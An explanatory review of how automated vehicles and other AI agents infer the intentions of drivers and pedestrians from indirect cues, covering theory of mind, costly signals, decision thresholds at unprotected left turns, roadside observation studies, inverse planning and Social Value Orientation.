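# How AI agents infer the intentions of people and other AIs from indirect cues

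## What it means to read another agent from indirect cues

An automated vehicle (AV), meaning one that is currently driving itself, is waiting at a junction to turn left across the oncoming lane. A car is approaching in that lane and no green arrow protects the turn, so the AV should go only if the gap is large enough or the other driver lets it through. The two vehicles have exchanged no messages, so the AV has to guess what the driver will do from the car's speed, its distance, and perhaps the appearance of the car or the person in it.

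People constantly infer the intentions of others from indirect cues, mostly without noticing. Doing so has become an engineering problem because AI agents now work in mixed environments, where humans and AI agents act side by side and affect one another. Most of the evidence comes from road traffic, though a software agent that must work with an unfamiliar partner faces much the same difficulty. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, gives the left turn the highest safety load because the car must judge the gap in oncoming traffic, watch for people on the crossing and stay stable through the turn at the same time.

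### Cues, signals, intentions and dispositions

Engineers call the agent that predicts and decides the ego agent, which here is the autonomous vehicle. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020), a review of 200 models, describes every road user by a physical state and an internal state. The physical state is position, heading and speed, which sensors can measure with some error. The internal state is the driver's goals, habits and understanding of the surroundings, which sensors can't measure. Drivers act on their internal state, and their actions change their physical state, so the ego agent has to infer the internal state from the physical changes it observes.

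The observer works backwards from an indirect cue, which is an observable fact that carries information about what an agent will do but that nobody produced as a message. The standard example is a driver slowing early. An explicit signal, such as a turn indicator, a hand wave or a text message, is made in order to inform others. The line between the two is not sharp. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counts accelerating and braking among the ways drivers communicate, along with waving and indicating, and a driver who brakes well before a junction may be doing it so that others will notice.

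An intention is what an agent is set on doing now, such as letting this car go first, while a disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as being generally courteous. Brown and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between what a driver is trying to do and the traits that affect how the driver will do it, except that their traits also include temporary conditions like fatigue and distraction. If the oncoming car brakes forty metres out, the AV has evidence of an intention, whereas if it saw the same car let two others out of side streets a minute ago, it has evidence of a disposition. Some researchers express this disposition as a number, Social Value Orientation, which measures the weight a driver gives to other people's reward relative to their own. Evidence of a disposition is useful before the driver has reacted to the AV, but it is easy to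 overrate, because a courteous driver may be late for work or may not have seen the AV.

Suppose instead that the AV's only evidence is that the oncoming car is old and dented. That is an appearance cue, a visible feature of a person or their belongings. It is relevant to the turn only through two generalisations, one about what sort of people drive such cars and another about how those people behave at junctions. Whether a machine may use such a cue is both a moral and a statistical question.

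The underlying idea is theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. Premack and Woodruff introduced the term in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, but assuming they exist makes it possible to predict behavior. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a person facing a problem, such as being locked in a cage, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. The chimpanzee consistently chose the solution. They proposed that it did so because it understood what the person was trying to do.

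### What there is to understand

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how machines and people might cooperate better, gives a fuller account of what understanding another agent involves. It covers the agent's behaviour, the preferences behind it, and the agent's beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs. At the junction, behaviour is whether the car will slow down, preferences include how much the driver minds a few seconds' delay, and beliefs start with whether the driver has seen the AV.

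A mistaken belief about what another agent believes can cause a crash. Suppose a driver brakes to let an autonomous vehicle (AV) through. When the AV does not move, the driver concludes that it has not noticed and accelerates, just as the AV sets off. Each had read the other's first intention correctly, but the driver was wrong about what the AV believed.

Dafoe and colleagues define understanding broadly: an agent understands another if it adequately takes the other's behaviour or its causes into account. Its predictions may be explicit, or implicit in a policy shaped by evolution or trial and error, so a system could qualify without ever representing a belief. Premack and Woodruff's definition is narrower because it requires the agent to attribute mental states. Much of the dispute over how to build machines that understand other agents is about whether they need to do this.

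In principle, knowing another agent's strategy would be enough to predict its behaviour, because a strategy, in game theory, is the complete set of responses an agent would make to whatever the others might do. But an observer sees only the response to what did happen. If one oncoming driver would brake when the AV edged forward and another would not, the two look the same while the AV sits still. Dafoe and colleagues add that most games have too many possible strategies to compute, and that agents often have reasons to misrepresent theirs. The driver who would brake, for example, does better if the AV never finds out. So an agent often does well to look for the causes of behaviour instead, since one cause, such as being in a hurry, predicts many responses. Causes can also be hard to infer, because people can disguise their preferences and may not have full conscious access to them.

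The AV can also act to find out what other drivers intend, as human drivers do when they inch forward and watch how the other car responds. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) built a planner on this principle in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*. For each movement the AV might make, a learned model generates several possible reactions from the surrounding cars. The planner tends to rate a movement as less risky if it would make the other drivers' intentions clearer.

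### Why some cues deserve more belief than others

If agents may misrepresent themselves, the AV needs some way to tell which observations to trust. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender loses nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and no third party can verify it. Cheap talk works well enough between agents who want the same thing, but badly in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can announce that they are going straight on, but the other can pretend not to have heard, as Dafoe and colleagues point out.

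A costly signal is an action that reveals something because faking it would take too much effort or sacrifice. The textbook case is a good grade in a hard course, which a student without the aptitude would struggle to get. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, a study of how states convince each other of their aims, Yoder (2026) stresses that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but not necessarily to an honest one. Early braking fits this description rather well. A driver who means to give way was going to slow down anyway, while one who means to get through first would lose speed and time. Either driver could flash the headlights without losing anything, and a flash can mean "go ahead" or "watch out".

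Some observations cannot be faked. The political scientist Robert Jervis called these indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* traces the idea to a 1970 book in which Jervis distinguished signals that an actor can send "on the cheap" from indices that are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to counterfeit. Dafoe and colleagues put the two on a single scale by treating an index as a signal whose cost is infinite for the wrong kind of agent. The AV can get many indices from physics. A car ten metres away at 50 km/h cannot stop in time even with hard braking on a dry road, so no wave or flash from its driver should persuade the AV to pull out.

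A cue that is hard to fake can still be poor evidence of intention, however. The dents in the old car are genuine, but they are evidence of the car's past, possibly under another owner, and are of very little help in predicting what its driver will do in the next three seconds.

### How sure the AV has to be

How good a reading has to be depends on what happens if it is wrong, and a small calculation shows by how much. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes earlier work that treats the left turn as a game for two players, in which one car turns or waits and the other keeps driving or slows down. The payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give for Chicken fit this situation, with going in place of driving straight and waiting in place of swerving. For the AV they are:

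| | Oncoming car yields | Oncoming car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| AV goes | 1.5 | 0 |
| AV waits | 1 | 0.5 |

Let *p* be the chance that the oncoming car yields. Going is worth 1.5*p* on average, and waiting is worth *p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), or 0.5 + 0.5*p*. Going is better when 1.5*p* exceeds 0.5 + 0.5*p*, which happens when *p* is above 0.5. With these payoffs, the AV may pull out as soon as the other car is slightly more likely to yield than not.

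That is obviously a bad way to drive, and it follows from the 0 in the corner, which makes a collision only half a point worse than waiting while the other car goes by. If a collision scores −10 instead, going is worth 1.5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which beats waiting only when *p* is above about 0.95. In general, if a collision scores −*C*, going is better only when the odds that the other car will yield are better than 2*C* + 1 to 1. That means 21 to 1 when *C* is 10, and 2,001 to 1 when *C* is 1,000.

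A cue must be very reliable to meet these odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all oncoming drivers yield at this junction, and that 90% of those who yield brake early, compared with 5% of those who do not. Seeing early braking raises *p* from 0.5 to just under 0.95. This is an excellent cue by most standards, but it still falls just short of the threshold for a crash penalty of 10. Now suppose a certain type of car makes up 30% of the yielders and 25% of the others. Seeing one raises *p* to about 0.55, which would be enough to decide what to do in the original game, where a crash carries no penalty, but is practically worthless when the penalty is 10.

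In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried to measure, in units of time, how much pedestrians want to avoid a collision. They had 27 pedestrians cross 20 times each in front of a small AV that followed a version of Chicken with repeated moves. The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds for real traffic, and they have good explanations for the difference: the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, a safety passenger could stop it, and the fitted value may partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss. The figure greatly changes when an AV should turn. If a successful turn saves five seconds and a failed one loses three, turning is worthwhile whenever *p*, the chance of success, is above 0.375. With a loss of a million seconds, it is worthwhile only if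 the turn would fail less than about five times in a million.

The calculation is stricter than real driving in one respect, because it allows the AV only one decision. A real AV can creep out, look again and stop, so it needs near certainty only at the point where it can no longer abort the maneuver.

Always waiting doesn't solve the problem either. Soni and Fox describe how pedestrians learn to step in front of a vehicle that yields to everyone, until it hardly moves. Tests of the left turn show both collisions and excessive caution, sometimes in the same system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, collided in 7 of 273 runs. In 245 of the other 266, its behaviour was rated "ultra-conservative", the most cautious category on the scale. All seven collisions came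 in runs that began with the two vehicles roughly a second or less from impact. In simulated left turns by Mustafa and colleagues, a planner that forecast the traffic without considering the AV's own movements had one collision and three deadlocks in 20 runs, while the planner that probes had no collisions and one deadlock. Twenty runs are too few to rank the planners, but all five in the comparison deadlocked more often than they collided.

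### Three views

Researchers disagree about how to estimate *p* and how much should depend on it. Some think the machine should explicitly infer what the other driver wants and believes, and predict from that. Others think it should learn what tends to happen next from large amounts of recorded behaviour, without inferring motives. A third group thinks guesses about other people are too unreliable to depend on heavily, so the machine should rely on explicit signals and on safety rules that hold whatever the other driver intends.

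These views differ on four questions. Does inferring intentions make a machine predict and drive better? How do people respond when a machine predicts their behavior and acts on the prediction? Can observers read an AI agent the same way they read a human driver, when its habits may have quite different causes? And is it acceptable for a machine to use a person's appearance to infer their intentions, even where appearance carries some information?

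## How drivers and pedestrians read each other

Drivers and pedestrians already anticipate each other's actions many times a day, as an AV must, and each of the three views rests on a claim about how they do it. Researchers who want machines to infer motives point out that drivers seem to reason about what others want. Those who would rather predict from data can reply that most driving is habit. Those who favour explicit signals tend to assume that road users signal to each other now, so some signals will be missing when a car has no driver. This last assumption is the easiest to check, because an observer can stand beside a road and count the signals.

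### Movement and gestures

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 989 crossings at six sites, one in Leeds, one in Athens and four in Munich, all on urban roads with a 50 km/h speed limit. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. Of these crossings, 701 were interactions, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

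In the 701 recorded interactions, nobody honked and two drivers flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, though the records cover drivers' hands in only 475 interactions, presumably because it is hard to see into a moving car. Pedestrians gestured about 6% of the time. Drivers mostly responded through their speed. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians had priority, nearly three quarters of drivers slowed down and over half stopped. At another Munich site, where pedestrians crossed without priority, none of the 25 drivers slowed down.

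Lee and colleagues also interviewed 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using information about the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, much more than information about the driver, and about half said they had used no information about the driver. The difference was not significant in Munich, where only 14 people answered.

More recent work mostly supports this. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, review 15 studies from 2024 and 2025 and rank vehicle movement first among the cues people use. Yee Mun Lee also led the roadside study, so the review is not fully independent of it. In one of the 15 studies, Felbel and colleagues had drivers on a German motorway keep a spoken diary of lane changes. Movement accounted for 42% of the communication the drivers described, context (such as the spacing of vehicles)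 for 45%, and explicit cues like indicators for only 13%.

Lee and Domeyer conclude that road users start with movement and use explicit cues more often as they get closer to each other. They also describe US work by Pipkorn and colleagues, who found that drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in both directions in 60% of encounters, usually near the beginning. Two-way exchanges between moving road users were rarest at zebra crossings and stop signs, where it was already largely clear who should go first. Gestures may therefore matter most in the few encounters where movement and markings don't make this clear. Lee and colleagues accept this, and expect more explicit communication in deadlocks, at short distances and on slower roads. Their count is good evidence about ordinary crossings on 50 km/h roads, but it can't show that AVs have no use for external displays.

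People also make mistakes when they read movement. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains one way to judge when a car will arrive without knowing its speed or distance. The car's image on the eye grows as it approaches, and dividing the image's size by its rate of growth gives the time left. A car that fills two degrees of the view and is growing by half a degree per second is about four seconds away. In the simulator experiment in *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019), participants noticed changes of speed quickly but overestimated how long faster vehicles would take to arrive. This probably explains why pedestrians in real traffic step out with less time to spare when the cars are fast. If an AV took such a pedestrian to be bold or determined to go first, it would be mistaking an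 error of perception for an intention.

### Eye contact

Road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers, but researchers disagree about whether it matters. Lee and colleagues list studies by Guéguen, Walker and Sucha that suggest eye contact plays a role, as well as work that points the other way. Guéguen's study was a field experiment on whether drivers stop for a pedestrian who stares at them. Dey and Terken found no major role for eye contact, and others report that pedestrians sometimes do not notice the driver.

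The roadside count cannot settle this. Lee and colleagues dropped the category "clearly made eye contact" from its protocol after a pilot because observers could not establish it with certainty. Yet 27% of the pedestrians they interviewed said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross, and 27% said the driver had returned it. The finding that explicit communication is rare therefore omits eye contact, which pedestrians reported far more often than observers saw anyone wave.

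The two sides may also be answering different questions. An experiment on staring tests whether a look can change what a driver does, while interviews test whether people normally rely on eye contact. It's quite possible that a stare makes some drivers stop and that most pedestrians never stare at drivers.

Engineers usually rely on a cue that is easier to see, the direction of the pedestrian's head relative to the vehicle. Many of the systems that *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018) surveys use it to estimate the pedestrian's awareness. Lee and Domeyer report a virtual-reality study by Theisen and colleagues in which head movements were the main early sign that a pedestrian intended to cross, and walking speed was the main sign later in the encounter. However, a turned head is better evidence that the pedestrian has seen the car than of who the pedestrian thinks will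 go first.

### A model of road users who anticipate each other

If most of the information is in movement, the next question is how much reasoning people do with it. In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for the simplest set of psychological assumptions that would reproduce five behaviours known from real traffic:

- Drivers who give way often brake harder than they need to and stop short of the crossing, which encourages the pedestrian to go.
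- Drivers who refuse to give way speed up.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has fully stopped.
- Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a yielding car.
- Pedestrians also hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding.

Researchers built simulated drivers and pedestrians, added assumptions one at a time, and ran each version with up to 100,000 combinations of settings. They rejected a version only if it couldn't produce the behaviour anywhere in the plausible range of settings, which is a fairly demanding test for rejecting a model.

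In the simplest version, a road user looks half a second ahead and chooses the action with the best payoff. Progress raises the payoff, while effort, being on a collision course and breaking a priority rule lower it. Pedestrians in this version hesitated in front of a yielding car and started crossing before it had stopped, though they tended to start too early. These two behaviours therefore do not require the pedestrian to think about the driver's intentions. The other three behaviours did not appear.

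Markkula and colleagues then added a limited theory of mind, in which each road user estimates whether the other intends to go first or yield. It can base this estimate on how well the other's movement fits each intention, or on which order would suit the other best. It can also allow for how its own actions affect the other's choice. In some versions of the model, pedestrians now hesitated in front of cars that were not yielding, because they were unsure what the driver would do. But no version made drivers stop short or speed up, because the simulated drivers looked only half a second ahead. Braking a little harder changes almost nothing for a pedestrian in that time, so the drivers saw no benefit in it.

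The remedy was to let road users value their whole future, with later rewards counting for less. To keep this manageable, each considered only two futures, passing first or passing second. When road users also had a theory of mind that accounted for their own influence on others, long-term valuation made drivers stop short, and also speed up a little when refusing to give way. A driver who is already braking enough to give way wants the pedestrian to cross soon and let the car continue. The driver works out that slowing further will make crossing more attractive to the pedestrian, and so brakes harder.

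The part of the model that does this work is a formula for the probability that the other road user will do *b* if I do *a*:

P(*b* | *a*) = exp(*A*(*b* | *a*)) / Σ exp(*A*(*b′* | *a*))

*A*(*b* | *a*) is the evidence for behaviour *b* given my action *a*. The sum covers everything the other road user might do, here crossing first or waiting, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the full framework, the evidence combines how much the other road user would gain from *b* if I did *a* with how well their movement so far fits *b*. Only the gain depends on what I do, and the simplest of the most successful versions used only the gain.

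In the left-turn calculation, the chance *p* that the other car would yield was fixed, but here *p* depends on what the driver does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence for waiting is always 0, while the evidence for crossing is 1 if the driver brakes gently and 3 if the driver brakes hard. The formula then gives a 73% chance that the pedestrian crosses after gentle braking and 95% after hard braking. Suppose also that the pedestrian's crossing is worth 0.5 to the driver after gentle braking and 0.45 after hard braking, which loses more speed, and that the pedestrian's waiting is worth −0.2 in either case. Gentle braking is then worth 0.31 on average and hard braking 0.42, so the driver does better by giving up some speed to influence the pedestrian.

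With long-term valuation, every version of the model that produced the other four behaviours lost the pedestrian's hesitation in front of cars that were not yielding. Markkula and colleagues restored it by adding noise to the pedestrian's perception. A pedestrian is then as likely to expect the car too late as too early, but expecting it too late is much more dangerous because the car may hit them. The simulated pedestrian therefore slowed down as a precaution. Adding noise to the decision instead only made the pedestrian walk sometimes faster and sometimes slower.

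### Tests and rival explanations

Markkula and colleagues compared the models with two experiments. In one, 60 people stood in a virtual-reality room and crossed between two approaching cars if they felt comfortable doing so. Over 7,200 trials, people tended to cross either soon after the first car had passed or, if the second car was yielding, when it had almost stopped. To reproduce this pattern, simulated pedestrians had to combine successive noisy observations of the car into a running estimate and accumulate evidence for moving before they committed to it. Markkula and colleagues used this experiment to choose among the remaining versions, so it is weaker evidence for the version they chose.

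In the other experiment, 32 pairs of people met as driver and pedestrian through a driving simulator linked to the virtual-reality room. The experimenters asked them to imagine being late for a meeting, and varied the car's distance and whether there was a zebra crossing. Over 1,280 interactions, the chosen model predicted well how often the pedestrian would go first in each condition, without being fitted to these data. However, Markkula and colleagues had excluded settings that left the simulated road users stuck at a standstill. Who goes first is also a coarse measure, because a model could predict it correctly and still be wrong about why drivers brake as they do.

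They acknowledge that the brain might use rules that link what people see directly to what they do, perhaps with no internal representation at all, and that such rules might fit just as well. They argue that the rules would still have to be highly complex to cover all five behaviours. That seems right, but it supports a claim about complexity, not about theory of mind.

Others are building models with less psychology in them. In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) studied 85 pairs of drivers who met in virtual reality at a junction without signs, each instructed to turn left. Their model leaves out beliefs and intentions and treats each driver as a controller whose steering and acceleration respond in proportion to the other car's position and the driver's own departure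 from an ideal path. DiPirro and colleagues point out that drivers probably react less to a car that is farther away, which a strictly proportional rule cannot represent. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) instead uses simulated road users that learn by trial and error under limits like those of human sight and movement.

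A more direct test is to ask people what they believe a vehicle is doing. *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation* (Tzigieras, 2025), a doctoral thesis that Markkula co-supervised, models these beliefs. A model in which pedestrians only watched for signs of braking did badly when the car kept a constant speed. A model in which they expected the driver to do whatever most benefited the driver captured most of the pattern but was less accurate when the car had nearly stopped. A combination of the two matched average beliefs almost perfectly, and did so again in a second experiment with new speeds and manoeuvres. This is better evidence that pedestrians consider the driver's interests than records of when they cross. However, asking people to judge the vehicle's behaviour may have prompted reasoning they would not do on an ordinary street.

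### When drivers think about other minds

In *Evaluating Mentalization during Driving*, Grasso, Lucifora and colleagues argue that people reason about other minds sparingly because it takes effort. An experienced driver on an empty motorway can follow rules and habits, but someone trying to cross a road in central Hanoi has to guess what everyone else intends. They think drivers switch to guessing when trusting the rules would be dangerous. They designed a simulator study to detect this switch from eye movements, using events such as a child running into the road, but the paper reports no results.

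Some evidence for the switch comes from brain scans. For *Neural substrates of driving behaviour*, Spiers and Maguire (2007) scanned 20 London taxi drivers while they drove through a detailed video-game version of the city. Afterwards the drivers watched a recording and described what they had been thinking at each moment. They often reported "coasting", or driving without any directed thoughts, for about 15 seconds at a stretch. Spiers and Maguire treated monitoring traffic and thinking about other people's minds as separate categories. Grasso and colleagues report that in Spiers and Maguire's related work, thoughts about minds came with more activity in brain regions that other studies link to theory of mind. So a driver can watch other cars closely without wondering what their drivers want. The method depends on memory, though, and drivers can't report inferences they made without noticing.

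Pedestrians also seem to avoid the effort of interpreting drivers' behaviour when they can. According to *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, when the gap is large they tend to rely on its size and pay little attention to the vehicle's behaviour. People who only watch traffic rarely mention motives either. When participants in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* described driving videos aloud, explanations of other drivers' behaviour, such as that someone was slowing down to look for an address, made up 3% of the references in one category and 2% in another.

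*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver that assumes others will obey traffic norms and keeps to its current plan until enough surprise has built up. In one scenario, the simulated driver has priority at a junction and another car fails to give way. After about three seconds the driver begins to doubt that the other car will comply, and in one example it brakes at five seconds. In some runs it brakes too late and crashes. The simulations do not show that people work this way, but they do show how relying on habit could lead to a crash.

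*Exploring the Intersection of Autism, Theory of Mind, and Driving Performance* (Plunk, Weitlauf and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who are worse at theory of mind also drive worse. Twenty-five people aged 13 to 22, many of whom had never driven, took a standard theory of mind test and then did 15 junction and merging tasks in a simulator. The six with the lowest scores collided with other vehicles significantly more often than the rest. In a task where a fast, aggressive car was merging ahead of them and a truck was nearby, half of these six went first, compared with under 10% of the highest scorers. Autistic and non-autistic participants had similar numbers of collisions.

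The result is suggestive, but six people is a very small group. They also steered more at junctions where the task needed little or no steering, and spent more time looking at the speedometer, so poor control or attention could explain the collisions. The paper reports the same test statistic for collisions and steering, which may be a copying error.

Some researchers reject the idea that understanding other people requires access to a hidden mental state, a tradition that Grasso and colleagues trace to the philosophers Ryle and Wittgenstein. On this view, a driver's intention to give way is visible in how the car moves in that situation, and other road users respond to it directly. The view fits the roadside evidence well. It has more trouble with a driver who brakes, gets no response and concludes that the AV has not noticed, because the driver's movements have not yet revealed that belief.

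### Differences between places and people

The meaning of a cue depends partly on where it occurs. Lee and colleagues found that pedestrians in Athens were more likely than those in Leeds or Munich to make eye contact to show they meant to cross. They were also more likely to say they had used no information from the vehicle or driver. At the Athens junction, 84% of pedestrians kept their pace as they crossed, compared with 41% at the Leeds junction and 21% at the Munich one.

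Culture may not explain this difference, because the people observed differed in other ways too. Men walking alone made up 65% of those observed in Athens and 30% in Leeds, where the site was at a university and 83% of pedestrians looked between 18 and 30. The roads and traffic also differed, and Lee and colleagues advise caution for that reason. An AV developer would have to adjust to the behaviour at each place whatever its cause, but the cause affects how widely the adjustment should apply. It should cover all of Athens if Athenians in general walk more boldly, but not if only middle-aged men at one junction do.

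Local traffic rules produce habits that may depart from the rules. Lee and Domeyer describe a study by Zhang and Theisen of German junctions where traffic from the right has priority. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to ignore the rule. Both were more likely to give up their priority if they were turning right, had arrived later, or faced someone already near the centre of the road. A machine that used only the rule to predict who was about to go would often be wrong.

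Individual differences are harder to establish. In another study from the same review, Mohammadi and colleagues found that professional drivers were less likely to yield to cyclists. The pedestrian's race can also affect whether drivers stop. Lee and Domeyer call the findings on demographic influences mixed, and think this may be because most studies look for differences without a theory of what would cause them. Differences in disposition may matter more. Markkula and colleagues found that their simulated drivers sped up less than real drivers do when refusing to give way. One explanation they offer is that real drivers also want to shorten the pedestrian's wait, and they suggest adding Social Value Orientation to the model to account for this.

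### One movement, several explanations

Even in one place, the same movement can have several causes. In *Investigating Contextual Variations in Explaining Plausible Narratives of Social Intention in Driving*, a bachelor's thesis that surveys the literature, Oh (2026) gives the example of a driver hesitating at a junction, which a defensive driver may see as caution and an aggressive one as incompetence. A pedestrian who lingers at the kerb may be waiting for a gap, distracted, or politely letting the car go first. Oh argues that there are more plausible explanations where rules and physical constraints are weak, as in a car park, than where they are strong, as at a toll gate. Oh also thinks that when people label the same scene differently, designers should treat the disagreement as information about the scene instead of averaging the labels.

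A single observer can also change their mind within seconds. *Human Cognition Models to Inspire AVs in Interaction Scenes*, a page by NC State's Intelligent Cognitive Ergonomics Lab, describes one viewer watching a dashboard video of a pedestrian standing between two lanes. At first the viewer was unsure whether the pedestrian would cross in front of the car. After about five seconds the viewer decided he would not, since he was facing the other way and cars were still coming. Two seconds later the pedestrian was moving back and forth, the traffic had slowed, and the viewer expected him to cross. Less than two seconds after that, he ran to the opposite side of the road, away from the car. The lab has collected such judgments from 75 people on 210 videos.

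The viewer had a sensible reason at each step, and the reasons mixed visible details, such as the direction of the pedestrian's feet, with guesses about what he was looking for. Anyone could check the prediction by seeing whether he crossed in front of the car, but that could not show whether, at seven seconds, he had meant to do so and then changed his mind.

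## The case for inferring other agents' motives explicitly

Researchers who want machines to infer motives argue that motives carry over from one situation to the next. A driver who wants to get home quickly and safely wants the same at every junction, including junctions unlike any in the recorded data. A machine that has inferred this goal can work out what the driver would do at a new junction, while one that has only learned which movements usually follow which depends on the new junction resembling the old ones.

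Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, note that some earlier programs for recognising goals needed a large set of recorded actions to learn how people with each goal behave. If people pursue their goals fairly efficiently, a program can instead calculate how they would behave, even in a place where nobody has recorded any actions. Infants seem to expect this efficiency. In experiments that Baker and colleagues describe, babies of six to twelve months who had seen a shape move efficiently towards a goal expected it to do so again after its surroundings changed.

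Engineers have more practical reasons to infer motives explicitly. In *Enabling Courteous Vehicle Interactions through Game-based and Dynamics-aware Intent Inference*, Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that purely data-driven predictors often need large collections of labelled camera and laser data, and that their predictions can be hard to explain or trust in new conditions. If an autonomous vehicle that infers motives pulls out when it shouldn't, an engineer can at least see that it judged the other driver to be courteous. Motives may also be a compact way to describe behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to infer preferences, traces this idea to Ng and Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, is often much simpler than a full account of what the agent does.

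### Inverse planning

Inverse planning infers an agent's goals or preferences by finding which ones would make its observed actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts from a goal and works out the actions that would achieve it. Baker and colleagues proposed inverse planning as an explanation of how people understand each other's actions.

The agents in Baker and colleagues' experiments are dots moving through a simple maze. Each step carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational agent would take the shortest path. The researchers assume that agents are noisily rational, meaning that they can take any action but take better ones more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(*β* × value), much like the formula that Markkula and colleagues use for pedestrians, and a higher *β* means less noise. If one of two actions has a value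 1 unit higher, the agent picks it 88% of the time when *β* is 2 and 62% of the time when *β* is 0.5.

This gives the probability of the actions for an observer who already knows the goal. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first term on the right measures how well the goal explains the actions, and the second measures how plausible the goal was beforehand. The observer multiplies the two for each possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. To predict the agent's next action, the observer works out what the agent would do under each goal and averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its goal.

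The formula includes the environment because the same movement can suggest different goals in different surroundings. Suppose a wall stands between the agent and two goals, A at the top and B at the bottom, and the agent goes round the top of the wall. If the wall is solid, the agent had to go that way to reach either goal, so the detour fits both about equally well. If the wall has a gap that leads straight to B, an agent heading for B would probably have used it, so the detour suggests A. People who watched these animations rated A nearly twice as likely as B when there was a gap. Similarly, an AV can't infer anything about a driver's courtesy when the driver brakes for a queue of traffic, but it may be able to infer a good deal when the driver brakes on a clear road.

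In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 animations and judged the agent's goal partway through. The best model allowed the agent to change its goal occasionally. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. However, a simple rule that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards reached 0.96. It failed mainly on a small set of trials in which the last move was ambiguous and only the earlier path made the goal clear. In a second experiment, people judged in hindsight what the agent had been aiming for at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model with changing goals, 0.57 for the one with a fixed goal and 0.91 for the simple rule. People therefore seem to use the whole path, although a much cruder method usually gives the same answer.

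The experimenters also gave the participants a lot of help by telling them that the dots were intelligent aliens and marking the three possible goals with letters. An AV needs its own list of what drivers might want. These experiments also don't test whether inferred goals carry over to new surroundings, because even the experiment on predicting future actions kept the surroundings the same. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, had used inferred goals to predict actions in new situations, but in a simple animated world.

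Goals can also concern other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied inverse planning to cases such as one agent helping another up a hill or getting in its way. In traffic, helping and hindering are usually matters of degree, because a driver who lets someone in gives up only a few seconds of their own journey.

### An angle for courtesy

In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) built a system that estimates how selfish or altruistic each driver is. They argue that autonomous vehicles (AVs) drive too cautiously because they do not understand the people around them, and that this caution creates its own dangers. They cite an analysis of Californian incidents in which human drivers had rear-ended the AV in 57% of crashes, often because the AV had acted unexpectedly.

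Their measure is Social Value Orientation (SVO), which they write as an angle, *φ*:

utility = cos(*φ*) × own reward + sin(*φ*) × other's reward

A driver at 0° is egoistic, or individualistic, and considers only their own reward. A prosocial driver, at 45°, gives both rewards equal weight, and an altruistic driver, at 90°, considers only the other's. A competitive driver, at −45°, will give up some reward to reduce the other's. Psychologists measure SVO by asking people to divide rewards between themselves and someone else. In these tests, about 50% of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic.

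Suppose, for example, that braking for the AV at the left turn lowers the oncoming driver's reward by 1 and raises the AV's by 2, while driving on changes neither. Braking is then worth −cos(*φ*) + 2 sin(*φ*) to the driver. This is positive when tan(*φ*) is more than one half, so the driver brakes if *φ* is above about 27°, which means a prosocial driver would brake but an egoistic one would not.

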